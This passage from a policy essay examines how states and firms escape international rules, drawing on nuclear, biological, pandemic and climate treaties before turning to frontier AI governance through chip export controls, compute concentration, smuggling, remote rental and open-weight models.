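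So the mechanism deals with leakage better than with free-riding. Its modest design may still be an advantage, because it gives other governments less to retaliate against. Russia still challenged it at the World Trade Organization in 2025, and India and China have objected to it. The EU addresses Barrett's old worry about measurement by limiting the charge to fairly simple goods and setting default values for producers who supply no reliable figures.

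### The case against closing every exit

If governments met all five conditions, a mistaken rule would apply everywhere. If each of 20 independent drug regulators has a 10 percent chance of wrongly banning a useful medicine, about two will ban it, and they can learn from patients in the other countries. If a single regulator with the same error rate decides for the world, there is a 10 percent chance that nobody gets the medicine, and then no country would have patients whose results could reveal the mistake.

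National regulators have been both too lax and too strict. The US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that West Germany and dozens of other countries allowed in the late 1950s and that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. But it did not approve the heart drug propranolol for angina until 1973, years after British doctors had begun to prescribe it. In each case people could compare countries and see which regulator had been right.

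In *Rules for Robots*, an AI policy paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Broughel stresses that regulators may mistake a harmless technology for a dangerous one, as well as the reverse. He adds that preventive rules tend to make societies poorer, which leaves them with less to spend on coping with other dangers. He also warns that a pause on advanced AI might restrain careful developers and leave the field to rogue states or terrorists. This last warning applies to a rule with gaps and weakens as the gaps close, but closing them also increases the danger that one regulatory mistake will affect the whole world.

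Exit also protects people from their rulers. Nearly 3 million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. When Hungary opened its border in 1989, thousands more East Germans left through it, others demonstrated at home, and the East German regime collapsed within months. Hirschman, who had introduced the terms exit and voice, later wrote that the two had strengthened each other in East Germany. Being able to move also protects firms from officials who demand bribes and governments that seize property, because a government that abuses a firm may lose it.

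In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, Thierer (2023) doubts that anyone could run a worldwide system of control. Somebody would have to set it up, pay for it and persuade every government to open its laboratories. The same research can have good and bad uses, so inspectors would need to watch scientists constantly, and rogue governments would cheat anyway. Thierer also cites the view that global totalitarianism would itself be an existential risk. A worldwide tyranny would have no foreign rivals and no refugees abroad to organise against it.

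These objections are in tension, because a worldwide rule that is impossible to enforce is unlikely to become a perfect tyranny. But a system could easily have both problems if it were strong enough to harass ordinary researchers and too weak to stop a determined government.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument on the other side in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, but it could not uninvent one if it did.

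Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could release the same energy with glass, metal and a battery. A ban in most countries would not have been enough, because a few people anywhere might destroy a city. If one person in a million wanted to, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide, and police who stopped 99.9 percent of them would still miss eight.

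The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from doing things almost everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to solve its collective problems, and people's motives vary widely. For the worst cases, he describes a system in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones that computers monitor constantly. Bostrom acknowledges the danger of such a system and does not recommend building it now, but he argues that it might be worth having if the alternative were the end of civilisation.

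The argument rests on a possibility to which nobody can assign a reliable probability. It still shows that freedom to leave cannot be an absolute principle, because other countries could not learn from a haven's experiment if it killed everyone. But it justifies the surveillance only for a black ball that almost anybody could use. If the danger requires a large factory, a rare material or a big team, it calls for monitoring those instead, and a few states may be able to do that.

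### Narrow rules that members can change

A worldwide rule can be narrow. The Montreal Protocol lists specific chemicals, and governments enforced it mainly by controlling the factories that made them and the trade in them, without having to monitor private conversations. The protocol also limits quantities but lets each country choose how to meet the limits, by tax, quota or ban, so countries can still learn from one another's methods. A narrow rule like this only works when the dangerous activity depends on something easy to recognise. Thierer argues that AI does not, because data and computing power are widely available and have many harmless uses, although the most advanced AI chips may be an exception.

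An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last, but it also gives power to whoever wants the rule to end. If a ban lapses after ten years unless three-quarters of states renew it, any group of more than a quarter can end it by doing nothing, or demand concessions in return for its votes. For a danger that could be irreversible, a rule that continues until its members change it, with reviews on fixed dates, is safer. The ozone treaty requires a scientific review at least every four years. Members can then vote to tighten or loosen the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. A change needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, and it binds every member, including those that voted against it.

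Exceptions can correct smaller errors. For years the members allowed some CFC production for asthma inhalers, because patients needed them and no good substitute was ready. A researcher or firm that believes a ban is too broad could likewise apply to do specific work under supervision, and the decision would be public.

Voting rights belong to governments, and many governments do not represent their people. For someone living under a dictatorship, the government's vote at an ozone meeting does not replace the ability to leave. But a rule can prevent an activity from moving abroad without preventing people from doing so. A worldwide ban on one kind of virus experiment, for example, would not stop a virologist from emigrating. The risk is that governments would use the means of enforcement for other purposes, as some have used Interpol's wanted notices to pursue critics who had fled abroad.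 A power to inspect only listed equipment and materials is harder to misuse in this way than a general power to search or arrest.

An effective rule also doesn't have to forbid states to leave. A member of the Montreal Protocol can withdraw with a year's notice after four years under the protocol's limits. It would then face the trade ban and lose any money it received from the fund. So far, no member has withdrawn.

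## Leaving treaties and cheating inside them: nuclear weapons and disease

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has almost as many members as the Montreal Protocol. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* counts 191, including North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and has since tested six nuclear bombs. Even when nearly every state joins a treaty, members can leave lawfully, cheat in secret, or obey the rules and let others pay for enforcing them.

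### The nuclear bargain

The NPT took effect in 1970 and divides its members into two classes. The treaty text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify. They promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members with the technology are supposed to share it.

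That right lets a member get close to a bomb without breaking the treaty. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A power reactor might burn uranium enriched to 4.5 percent, while a bomb needs about 90 percent. Most of the work is in the early steps. By the standard measure of enrichment effort, reaching 4.5 percent takes roughly three-quarters of the work needed for a bomb, and reaching 60 percent takes about 99 percent of it.

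India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never joined the NPT. India and Pakistan have tested bombs, and Israel almost certainly has some but has never confirmed it. None of them violated the treaty, because they had never agreed to it. India, Pakistan and Israel would have to disarm to join, as South Africa did before it joined in 1991. Staying out used to deny them access to most foreign nuclear technology, but in 2008 the countries that export it made an exception for India, which had become a valuable partner. The ozone treaty's members never made such an exception for a state that rejected the controls.

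The five nuclear-weapon states have also been slow to keep their side of the bargain. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) reported in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that these states worked together at the treaty's spring 2026 review conference to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft agreement. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreement.

### Three months' notice

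Under Article X, a member can leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and state what the events are. The member judges for itself whether they are serious enough.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. The treaty allows 18 months to bring an inspection agreement into force, but North Korea took until 1992. Samples taken by IAEA inspectors soon suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. When the agency asked to see two more sites, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium work in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

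The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it declared that it was leaving almost at once because only one day of its old notice period remained. It tested its first bomb in October 2006. The other members have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid.

That legal question mattered less than the some 8,000 used fuel rods North Korea had kept in storage during the freeze. The rods held enough plutonium for several bombs, and North Korea could extract it within months.

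When a state announces that it will leave the treaty, other states can stop it from building a nuclear weapon only if they can agree on a response and make it felt before the weapon is finished. Suppose they need a year. If a country with no enrichment plant needs five years to build a bomb, they have four years to spare. A country with a store of nearly bomb-grade uranium might need only a few months. Limiting that country's uranium would help even if it kept the right to leave. Abolishing the right to leave would not, because the country could build the bomb while still in the treaty.

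A 2015 agreement limited Iran's uranium. American officials estimated that under it Iran would need about a year to make enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon, up from two or three months. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. In July 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put the time at one or two weeks, although building a working bomb would have taken longer.

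### Iran in late 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Just before the attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since, and the agency cannot verify what happened to the uranium, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

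On 9 September 2026 the IAEA voted to refer Iran to the Security Council. On 12 November Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the authorities to consider leaving the NPT, as Diao and Shadati (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. By 23 November members of parliament had registered bills to withdraw, and one member, Ebrahim Azizi, said that members had the will to pass them, according to Tserkovny (2026) in the Russian magazine Profile.

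Iran was still a member in late November, but other countries could learn little about its uranium from that. Withdrawal would end its legal duty to let inspectors return. Iran says it will let them return when conditions permit, but it refuses to discuss inspections while President Trump threatens further attacks. It has also asked the IAEA to keep its information confidential, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme. A government has a reason to keep inspectors out if it fears their findings will help someone choose bombing targets, whether or not it wants nuclear weapons.

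### Who pays for punishment?

Time to respond is useful only if other states use it. They had more than three years between North Korea's withdrawal and its first nuclear test, or 13 years counting from its first notice of withdrawal.

Punishing an offender is a public good. If sanctions stop a country from getting the bomb, they protect everyone, including states that kept trading with it. Suppose ten countries trade with the offender. A country that stops trading loses 3 but makes the offender more likely to give in, which is worth 1 to each of the ten. The ten together gain 10 and lose 3, but the country that stopped is 2 worse off, so each country leaves sanctions to the others. Social scientists call this the second-order free-rider problem. The temptation to keep trading can also grow as more countries impose sanctions, because the offender has to sell its goods cheaply to anyone who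 will still buy them.

The sanctions on North Korea show what sanctions can achieve and how they fail. By the end of 2017, the Security Council had banned most North Korean exports and limited the country's refined oil imports to 500,000 barrels a year. China bore most of the cost because it accounted for nearly all of North Korea's trade. Chinese customs figures show that imports from North Korea fell by 88 percent in 2018, so China was enforcing at least part of the ban. But a UN panel of experts found that tankers were evading the oil limit by transferring fuel between ships at sea.

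In March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen of the council's 15 members voted to keep it, and China abstained. Russia was then using North Korean shells in its war against Ukraine, so it was gaining from the offender as well as leaving the work to others. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team, but it has no UN mandate. Even criticizing North Korea has become difficult. Flatoff and Kimball report that negotiators at the 2026 NPT conference dropped a paragraph about its weapons, apparently because Russia objected.

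One powerful state can sometimes solve the problem by punishing those who won't penalize violators. The United States can threaten to cut foreign banks off from dollars if they deal with a country under sanctions, and few banks would take that risk. But enforcement then depends on US policy, which can change, as US support for India's exception shows.

### A weapons ban without inspectors

Punishing a violation also requires detecting it. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no way to verify that members obey it. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres complained about this in December 2026. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union could have used its veto there to block action against itself.

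In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The American government suspected a weapons programme. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and no international inspector had the right to check. Foreign governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, 20 years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

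The lack of inspections may also have encouraged the cheating. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, said he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. President Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but the United States had no good way to prove it.

Members of the biological weapons convention spent six years negotiating an inspection system before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would probably miss a hidden programme and could expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research. The first objection has some merit, because medical and weapons laboratories can look much alike. Iraq, an NPT member, hid a weapons programme from nuclear inspectors until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, partly because they visited only the sites it had declared. The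 IAEA then drew up a stronger inspection agreement, but accepting it is voluntary. A working group on strengthening the biological convention was still meeting in Geneva in December 2026.

### Why a government might hide an outbreak

A government may also want to hide a natural epidemic. Suppose reporting a new disease would contain it but cost the country 10 in lost trade and tourism. If the government says nothing, the outbreak has a 70 percent chance of dying out unnoticed and a 30 percent chance of spreading, which would cost the country 25 and the rest of the world 500. The country's expected loss from silence is 7.5, less than the 10 it would lose by reporting, so a selfish government keeps quiet. The rest of the world then faces an expected loss of 150. Compensation of 3 would be enough to make the government report.

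In November 2002 people in the Chinese province of Guangdong began to fall ill with SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease. China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. The WHO's members revised their rules in 2005, and a government must now report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO can also follow up reports from other sources, which makes it riskier for a government to hide an outbreak. But it cannot fine a government that does so, and it has no fund to compensate fully a government that loses money by reporting one. When South Africa promptly reported the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, Britain and many other countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days. South Africa's government complained that these countries were punishing it for its skill in detecting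 the variant.

### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

The WHO's members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but it cannot take effect until it has an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The annex will cover how countries share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them.

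The dispute goes back at least to 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the WHO. It objected that foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The agreement therefore asks participating manufacturers to aim to reserve 20 percent of their output for the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it free.

African countries want providers to keep control of samples and data, and want companies to accept the provider's terms and sign a contract with the WHO to get access. The European Union prefers to build on existing laboratories and databases, with access rules that vary by use. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that the EU and other industrialised countries fear that strict contracts from the first stages of research would slow the work and lead companies and scientists to bypass the system, a form of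 regulatory exit.

Withholding pathogens may also be a weak threat. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, points out that a company may be able to get the same pathogen elsewhere. Once a virus crosses a border, one country that shares it freely can undo every other country's refusal. Love proposes imposing the obligations when a company seeks approval to sell its product, because governments have more power over it then. But much of this power belongs to the rich countries where the largest customers are, and they would have to use it against their own manufacturers. Pakistan, speaking for its region, told negotiators that finding a pathogen somewhere is no substitute for timely and traceable access under agreed rules.

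The negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and got another year. In November they repeated their commitment to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). A month earlier, 153 countries had voted for a UN declaration on pandemics and only the United States, Israel and Argentina had voted against it, according to La Nación's *La Argentina rechazó una declaración de la ONU* (2026). The declaration is not binding, so it commits no government to share anything.

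### Leaving the WHO

President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO on 20 January 2025, and his administration says the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. The US health department's *Fact Sheet US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* blames the organisation's handling of COVID-19 and says the United States paid far more than its share, about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions. As with Kyoto, a government that others might call a free-rider describes itself as the victim of free-riding. It says it will keep working directly with other countries on outbreaks, but it also stands to benefit from warnings that the WHO's remaining members pay for.

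The WHO does not accept that the United States has left. Its constitution has no general provision for withdrawal. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave with a year's notice, but Congress required it to pay what it owed. It still owes about $280 million for 2024 and 2025, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. In May 2026 the members agreed to suspend its vote from May 2027 if it does not pay. The suspension would not burden the other members, but it would matter little to a government that has already brought its staff home.

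The loss of American money had a much larger effect. The WHO cut its planned two-year base budget by 21 percent, or about $1.1 billion, to $4.2 billion, and laid off nearly a quarter of its staff. The United States had been paying nearly $1.4 billion every two years, so other donors seem to have replaced only a little of the money, although the budget cut and the American payments do not cover quite the same programmes.

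Argentina has also announced that it is leaving the WHO. The members took note and decided no further action was desirable for now, according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*. Leaving a country's membership status unresolved can be useful. When seven Soviet-bloc countries tried to leave in 1949 and 1950, the WHO listed them as "inactive members", and they later returned by paying a fraction of their debts.

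### Do treaties change what states do?

Despite these visible failures, most members of most treaties seem to comply. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally try to keep their promises, and that violations often come from unclear rules or a lack of money and skill. If so, help will often work better than punishment. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance is high because most treaties are shallow. Finus explained Kyoto's large membership the same way.

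Suppose 80 of 100 states have no interest in a weapon and join a treaty banning it, while the other 20 stay out and build it. Every member complies, but the treaty hasn't changed any state's behavior. To measure a treaty's effect, researchers have to separate it from the effect of whatever led states to join.

Researchers have tried to test whether accepting a rule changes what governments do, using an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for foreign trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted the rule were less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that most of the difference came from which governments chose to accept it. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments that had accepted the rule with similar ones that had not, and still found an effect.

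The Biological Weapons Convention is the sceptics' best case here. The United States had given up its biological weapons before the convention existed, and the Soviet Union built more after signing it. The treaty seems to have changed neither programme, though it may have discouraged other countries from starting one.

The evidence on nuclear weapons is more favourable. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. That forecast may have been too gloomy, and American protection gave many allies less reason to want a bomb. South Korea had a secret weapons programme when it ratified the NPT in 1975. In 1976, under heavy American pressure, it gave up its plan to buy a plutonium plant. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in 2016 that NPT members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons, even after allowing for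 how readily each state joins treaties in general. Their method cannot fully rule out that some states joined because they had already lost interest in the bomb.

A treaty can also be useful when a member breaks its promise. North Korea had to let inspectors in because it had joined the NPT, and they found signs of undeclared plutonium 14 years before its first nuclear test.

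## Can frontier AI development move out of a rule's reach?

Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and plutonium. The nearest equivalent in frontier AI is compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips (Barnett and Scher, 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*). It also takes a data centre to house them, skilled researchers, and a company to fund the work. A developer that wants to escape a safety rule has to get all of these beyond the rule's reach, so its ability to leave depends on the input that is hardest to move. A finished model is much easier to move because it is a file.

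### The company's address

A company can change its legal home in days. In October 2023 the United States barred sales of advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, a newly formed company in Singapore became the owner of Megaspeed, a cloud-computing start-up. Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, then raised billions of dollars and spent the money on AI chips. Suppliers shipped the chips without a licence because on paper the buyer was Singaporean, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). The chip designer Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, and the US Justice Department is investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

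Lawmakers can make relocation less useful by tying a rule to where a company sells its models. The European Union's AI Act covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, regardless of where the company is based or trained the model. A developer that moved to Singapore would still be covered unless it also gave up its EU customers. But a rule tied to sales misses models that a company trains and uses only in-house, which is a serious gap if the danger arises before release.

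### Have AI firms left?

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. He took this back within days, and OpenAI has since opened several offices there.

Companies have instead withheld products for a time, without moving the work of building them. OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the country's privacy regulator acted against it. Google brought its chatbot Bard to the EU about two months later than to most of the world. In 2024 Meta refused to license its new image-reading Llama models to EU companies, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Privacy law, rather than safety rules, seems to have prompted most of these decisions.

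Most major AI companies have accepted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the British think tank Chatham House, although Meta refused to sign it. OpenAI opposed a 2024 California safety bill, warning that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, and the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. No leading developer is known to have left California because of the law.

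This is weak evidence about stricter rules, because publishing a safety plan costs a company with billions in revenue too little to justify the expense of moving. Companies can also weaken rules by threatening to leave, even if none of them do. Chatham House attributes the EU's recent turn from safety towards "competitiveness" partly to industry pressure, and partly to fear of American retaliation and a wish for growth.

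### Where the compute is

Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

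The American share of compute may hardly change. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 the United States will still own about 69 percent, China about 15 percent, Europe 5 percent and the rest of the world 11 percent. The largest possible haven from a rule on training frontier models is therefore the United States.

Data centres move when a rule blocks them. Singapore stopped approving new ones from 2019 to 2022 because of their demand for land and power, and developers built in neighbouring Johor, Malaysia. Gulf states are now competing for AI data centres by offering cheap energy and state money. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In July 2026 BIS, the US bureau that runs export controls, announced that it was easing them for the Emirates. Epoch AI warned in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz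 could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

Gigawatt-scale data centres are hard to hide. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the buildings are visible in satellite images, which Epoch AI uses in part to estimate data centres' size. Sites in the Gulf also need American-designed chips, so the United States could make a safety rule a condition of the export licence. A Gulf state is therefore unlikely to become a haven for frontier training unless the United States allows it.

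### The chips

Only a few companies can make the best chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, according to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's designs account for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The fast memory beside the processor comes mainly from two South Korean firms and one American firm. A rule enforced at any of these points in the supply chain would reach developers in countries that never agreed to it.

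The United States has used this power since October 2022 to keep advanced chips from China. It did so to stay ahead of a rival, not to make AI safer, but the results show how well a rule on chips might work.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The estimate combines two methods. One starts from court cases and press investigations and allows for smuggling that nobody caught. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. Both involve a lot of guesswork, and the 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

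In the largest case, prosecutors allege that employees of the American server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that was passing them on to China. Trade figures also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

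The smuggled chips made up only about 3 percent of the world's stock, so the controls still left China far behind. But 660,000 smuggled chips was about as many as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. A single holdout that put its smuggled chips in one place could train a frontier model. In practice the chips went to many buyers, some of whom ordered only 200 or 300 at a time.

Governments can also loosen their own export controls. In January 2026 the United States stopped refusing by default to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China and began reviewing applications case by case, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the change could allow sales of up to a million chips, more than the middle estimate of all chips smuggled up to then. Congress is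 considering bills that would restrict sales of newer chips and chipmaking machines.

### Renting chips abroad

A developer can use chips without possessing them. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held data for training an AI model on rented servers with Nvidia chips, and the engineers planned to take the results home. This was generally legal, because the American controls covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

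On 19 November 2026 the United States closed much of this gap. Data centres with controlled chips now need a licence to provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying American company. The rule is only weeks old, and it works only if data centres know who really owns their customers, which was the problem in the Megaspeed case.

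Renting out chips is still easier to control than smuggling. A cloud provider can see that one customer has been using thousands of chips for weeks, and can cut off access in the middle of the work. No one can remotely monitor or shut off an ordinary chip once it has been smuggled to Shenzhen.

### The researchers

Researchers move between countries more easily than data centres do. In a 2022 survey of researchers with papers at a leading AI conference, MacroPolo found that 47 percent of the top fifth had earned their first degree in China, but only 28 percent worked there. In the United States, 18 percent had earned their first degree and 42 percent worked. These figures are old, and the share working in China had more than doubled between 2019 and 2022.

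Whole teams can move too. In 2025 Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and core engineers to Singapore and laid off most of its staff in China. At the end of the year Meta agreed to buy it, and China's commerce ministry announced a review of the deal. Beijing had already advised some leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States. A democracy would find such limits harder to justify, and a safety rule that depended on them would be a bad rule.

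Although researchers who emigrate can't move a data centre, they take with them knowledge of methods that reduce the number of chips a model needs. Their movement therefore gradually weakens a rule that relies on chips.

### Models that nobody can recall

A trained model is a large set of numbers called weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and let customers send requests. This lets them watch for misuse, refuse a customer or withdraw a model.

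The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. Once people have copied them, neither the developer nor a government can get them back. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. In 2023 researchers stripped the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered a block on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot, but Italians could still download the weights and run the model on their own machines.

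A rule on the use of such a model has to reach everyone who has a copy. Honest companies will obey it, but they are unlikely to attack a power grid anyway. Regulating development only requires reaching the developer, while the model is still in one place and depends on thousands of chips. So a government that could never control a model's users may still be able to stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model.

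A ban on publishing model weights works only if it covers the leading open-weight developers, and many of those are Chinese. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the best closed models of 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, from Amazon, was 177 days behind the closed models (Raschka 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). An American ban would therefore not have covered the most capable open-weight model.

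Other measurements put the lag somewhat higher. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) reported that the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. For that reason, Dborin did not take seriously the paper's own forecast, which extended the trend on one popular index and had the gap reaching zero on 3 December, the day on which Raschka measured 93 days. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for hacking skills.

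Open models have also spread widely. By August 2026 Fireworks, a company that runs them for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. That was twice what OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*

The lag between closed and open models limits how much time a closed model's safeguards can give the world to prepare. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). If an open model reaches the same ability five months later, those safeguards have given the world about five months. The lag in biology may differ, since a model can catch up on general tests and still be behind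 in a specialised skill.

### Which harms stay at home

How much these gaps matter depends on where the harm falls.

| Harm | Who suffers | Is a national rule enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring system rejects qualified women | Applicants where the employer uses it | Yes, if it binds employers |
| A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice | Its users | Mostly, if the provider needs local customers |
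| Criminals abroad use cloned voices for fraud | Victims in other countries | Partly, through banks and phone companies |
| Someone uses a model to make a virus or attack computer networks | People in any country | No |
| A developer loses control of a powerful system | People in any country | No |

For the first two harms, a country can set its own standards even if all its neighbours refuse, because a company that leaves takes the hazard with it, as the battery recyclers did.

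A strict country gains little against the last two if the same model is in use in a neighbouring country. It can still partly protect itself by securing its networks and making laboratories check orders for dangerous DNA. These defences work no matter who built the model, so they are especially valuable against open-weight models.

The answer also depends on which country makes the rule. If only Belgium regulated frontier training, the risk of losing control of AI would barely change. An American rule would cover most of the world's compute from the first day, leaving China as the main gap.

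### Does regulation hand the lead to rivals?

That gap is the basis of the most common political argument against AI safety rules, that a country that restrains its developers will fall behind one that does not. At a Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

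In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this position the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it rests on three false assumptions: that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers down a lot, and that a faster country is a safer one. On the first, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. Abiri therefore sees little sense in giving up lasting protection for an advantage that disappears within a year.

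But a short lead is easy to lose. Suppose a country is 93 days ahead and a rule slows its progress by 10 percent. It loses about 36 days of progress a year, so its rival catches up in about two and a half years. If the rule instead requires a 30-day test before each release, the lead in public models shrinks to 63 days and stays there, because researchers can work on the next model during the test. So people who worry about China have good reason to oppose some rules, but not all.

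The calculation also assumes that the rival's pace does not depend on the leader's. If the rival partly copies the leader, by studying published methods or training on the leader's outputs, it will slow down when the leader does. The race also depends on factors other than rules, such as compute. The United States has received about seven times as much compute as China since 2022, and a modest testing requirement would not change that.

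On the second assumption, Abiri argues that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research cited for this is about pollution control, where rules usually have little effect on competitiveness. That finding fits the American trade figures of the 1970s and 1980s, but nobody has tested whether it holds for a rule that would stop a company from training its best model.

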